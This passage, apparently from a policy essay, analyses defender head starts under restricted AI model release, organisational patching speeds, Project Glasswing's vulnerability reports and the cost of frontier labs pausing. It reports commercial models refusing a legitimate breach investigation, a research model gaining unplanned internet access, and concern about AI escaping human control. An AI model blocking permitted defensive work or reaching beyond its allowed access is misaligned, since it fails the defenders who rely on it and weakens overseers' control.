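A company can give selected defenders a model before it releases it to everyone. In Commey's model, this provides a real head start only if those defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose that defenders finish at a yearly rate *m*, attackers find a substitute at a yearly rate *s*, and the window lasts *w* years. The chance that neither has finished by time *t* is e^(−(m+s)t). Multiplying this by *m* and adding up over the whole window gives the chance that the defenders come first:

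m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)w))

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If m = 2 (deployment takes six months on average), s = 0.95 (a substitute takes just over a year on average), and the window is half a year, the formula gives 0.678 × 0.771, or about a 52% chance that defenders finish first. Attackers get a substitute first in 25% of cases, and in the other 23% the public release comes before either side has finished.

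| Change to the example | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Attackers half as fast | 57% |
| Window twice as long | 64% |
| Window never closes | 68% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 74% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than keeping the model from the public forever. In one of Commey's examples, where slow defenders (m = 0.5) face fast attackers (s = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing.

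Recent hacking lags of four to seven months suggest a faster rate than 0.95. If a substitute takes five and a half months on average, the chance in the example drops to 42%. If it always takes exactly five and a half months, the chance is 60%, because attackers never get it early. The fixed date is closer to how open-weight models appear.

The formula treats protection as a single event. If it is applied to many organisations, 52% of them can be expected to finish in time, and an attacker can choose targets from the rest.

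Restriction also delays defenders who were not selected for access. Commey shows that this gives well-resourced attackers the advantage whenever they find substitutes for the model faster than ordinary defenders do. In the paper's illustration, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, and after a year of restriction they have a 50% chance of holding an equivalent model, compared with 61% for the attackers. Such a gap is plausible between a spy agency and a town council, since the council will not buy stolen accounts or copy a model through its outputs.

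Safeguards can have a similar effect. When Hugging Face investigated its breach in July 2026, commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team had to use GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. This is one incident, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen.

A public release helps attackers with little skill or money, though, because they have hardly any other route to a strong model. It gives them nearly everything that restriction had withheld. Commey simulated 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31% and permanent control in 18%. Those shares changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the assumptions, so they are weak evidence about which policy is right.

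### How fast organisations install repairs

Organisations are slow to repair even flaws that criminals are already exploiting. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch such a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*).

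The table shows what share of organisations would have finished patching if attackers had to wait for the next open-weight model, assuming a constant patching rate.

| Median time to patch | Finished after 4 months | Finished after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 86% | 97% |
| 87 days | 62% | 82% |

The higher figures are too optimistic because some machines never get the repair. Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, found that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the US government listed a flaw as exploited, and that 9% had no prospect of closing soon. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) estimates that this 9% amounts to about 47 million cases.

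Attackers do not have to wait for the next model either. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). At the medians above, only 5% to 11% of organisations would have patched by then. *M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, so attackers often start before a patch exists.

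A lag of several months protects systems with a flaw only while nobody outside knows about the flaw. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it with a model they already have, as Epoch AI did with Firefox, so owners have days to install it. Many victims of EternalBlue had still not installed the patch after two months.

Extra effort has not shortened the delay. Qualys counted 68.7 million cases of known exploited flaws on its customers' systems in its earliest data and 527.3 million four years later. Organisations closed more cases than ever, and the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew faster. Qualys sells products for this problem and recommends automating the repairs, but its explanation fits Verizon's finding that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability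 exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploited flaws account for 31% of breaches and have overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. All of these data predate Mythos Preview.

These figures suggest that m = 2 is not a pessimistic guess. At a constant rate, a median of 87 days means an average of about four months, which includes only the time to install a repair that someone else has already written.

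### What Project Glasswing repaired

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to get repairs written before attackers had comparable models. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them.

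By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the first public count of flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws by early September. That was around the time GLM-5.3 gave outsiders similar skill at building exploits. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches and 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Since May, Anthropic had sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they had released just over three patches a day. At that rate, patching everything already reported would take almost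 four more years.

That estimate is too gloomy, since many reports will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without having an outside firm check them first, at many maintainers' own request. The results vary widely:

- The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports described no vulnerability. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine.
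- The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing software, received 372 reports and found no false positives in that batch, as pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, recounts. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and the project's own rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

Claude also overrates the danger. Where both had judged a flaw, Claude called 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%.

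*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, presents the project as a failure. It counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and says attackers have exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic reports 629 fixes instead of 217. VulnCheck counts entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that the patches came in time.

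Both totals leave out the partners' own software, which may be where Glasswing achieved most. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, though according to pancake that took more than 100 developers about two months. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, which makes the project's success hard to judge. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to being asked to trust Anthropic's account without details, though Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them while the flaws remain unfixed.

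In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for companies to scan their own code, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by the same date. A company can order its staff to fix its code, but an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer. So the few weeks that Leicht and Phillips-Robins had in mind may have been enough for a large software company, but five months were not enough for much of the open-source software that others depend on.

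Anthropic has responded by trying to speed up the repairs. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patched software into use. In August the company announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and wider access to Mythos 5 for defenders (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). These measures raise what Commey calls *m*, and that is the right use of the money.

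### Spending the lead on caution

A developer that is ahead can also pause to test its models or repair its security and still be ahead afterwards. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days, about 12% of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the public frontier in December.

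The next table shows how different amounts of caution would reduce a four-month lead if ability doubles every two months and the follower never slows down.

| What the leader does | Lead left | Leader / follower |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 4 months | 4 |
| Pauses for 11 days | 3.6 months | 3.5 |
| Pauses for a month | 3 months | 2.8 |
| Works at half speed for four months | 2 months | 2 |
| Pauses for four months | none | 1 |

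On these assumptions, a leader loses little ground by pausing briefly, and the actual loss may be even smaller. A follower that mostly copies would slow down too, and a leader that normally improves faster than its follower can make up the lost time. On scaling01's trend lines from July, Anthropic could make no progress 45% of the time and still keep the same lead over Moonshot in points, though Kimi K3.1 Pro later arrived sooner than those lines predicted.

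A company's managers also worry more about their American rivals than about Moonshot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in October, and a company that stops alone loses ground to the other American companies, however far behind the Chinese ones are. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the leading laboratories have suggested a coordinated slowdown but admit that none of them can bring one about alone.

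People who want to use the lead this way often worry that AI systems will escape human control. Toner thinks society has long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so Toner has less faith that it can adapt to them. Time to prepare for that danger is worth more before a model exists than after its release, and only the developers can provide that earlier time.

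But a pause at the frontier can shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If a follower would have reached some hacking ability in June on its own, and a pause delays the leader from January to February, defenders get four months with the better model instead of five. An 11-day pause would shorten a five-month window by about 7%. A leader can avoid this by pausing its training but giving defenders the models it already has, if they are safe enough to hand over.

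A pause also sets the leader back more when progress is faster. If ability doubles every seven months, a month's pause leaves the leader with about 9% less ability than it would have had. If it doubles every two months, the loss is about 29%. In a joint pause, participants wouldn't fall behind one another, but each would need to know that the others had really stopped. Toner sees some promise in chip features that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they would need much more engineering first.
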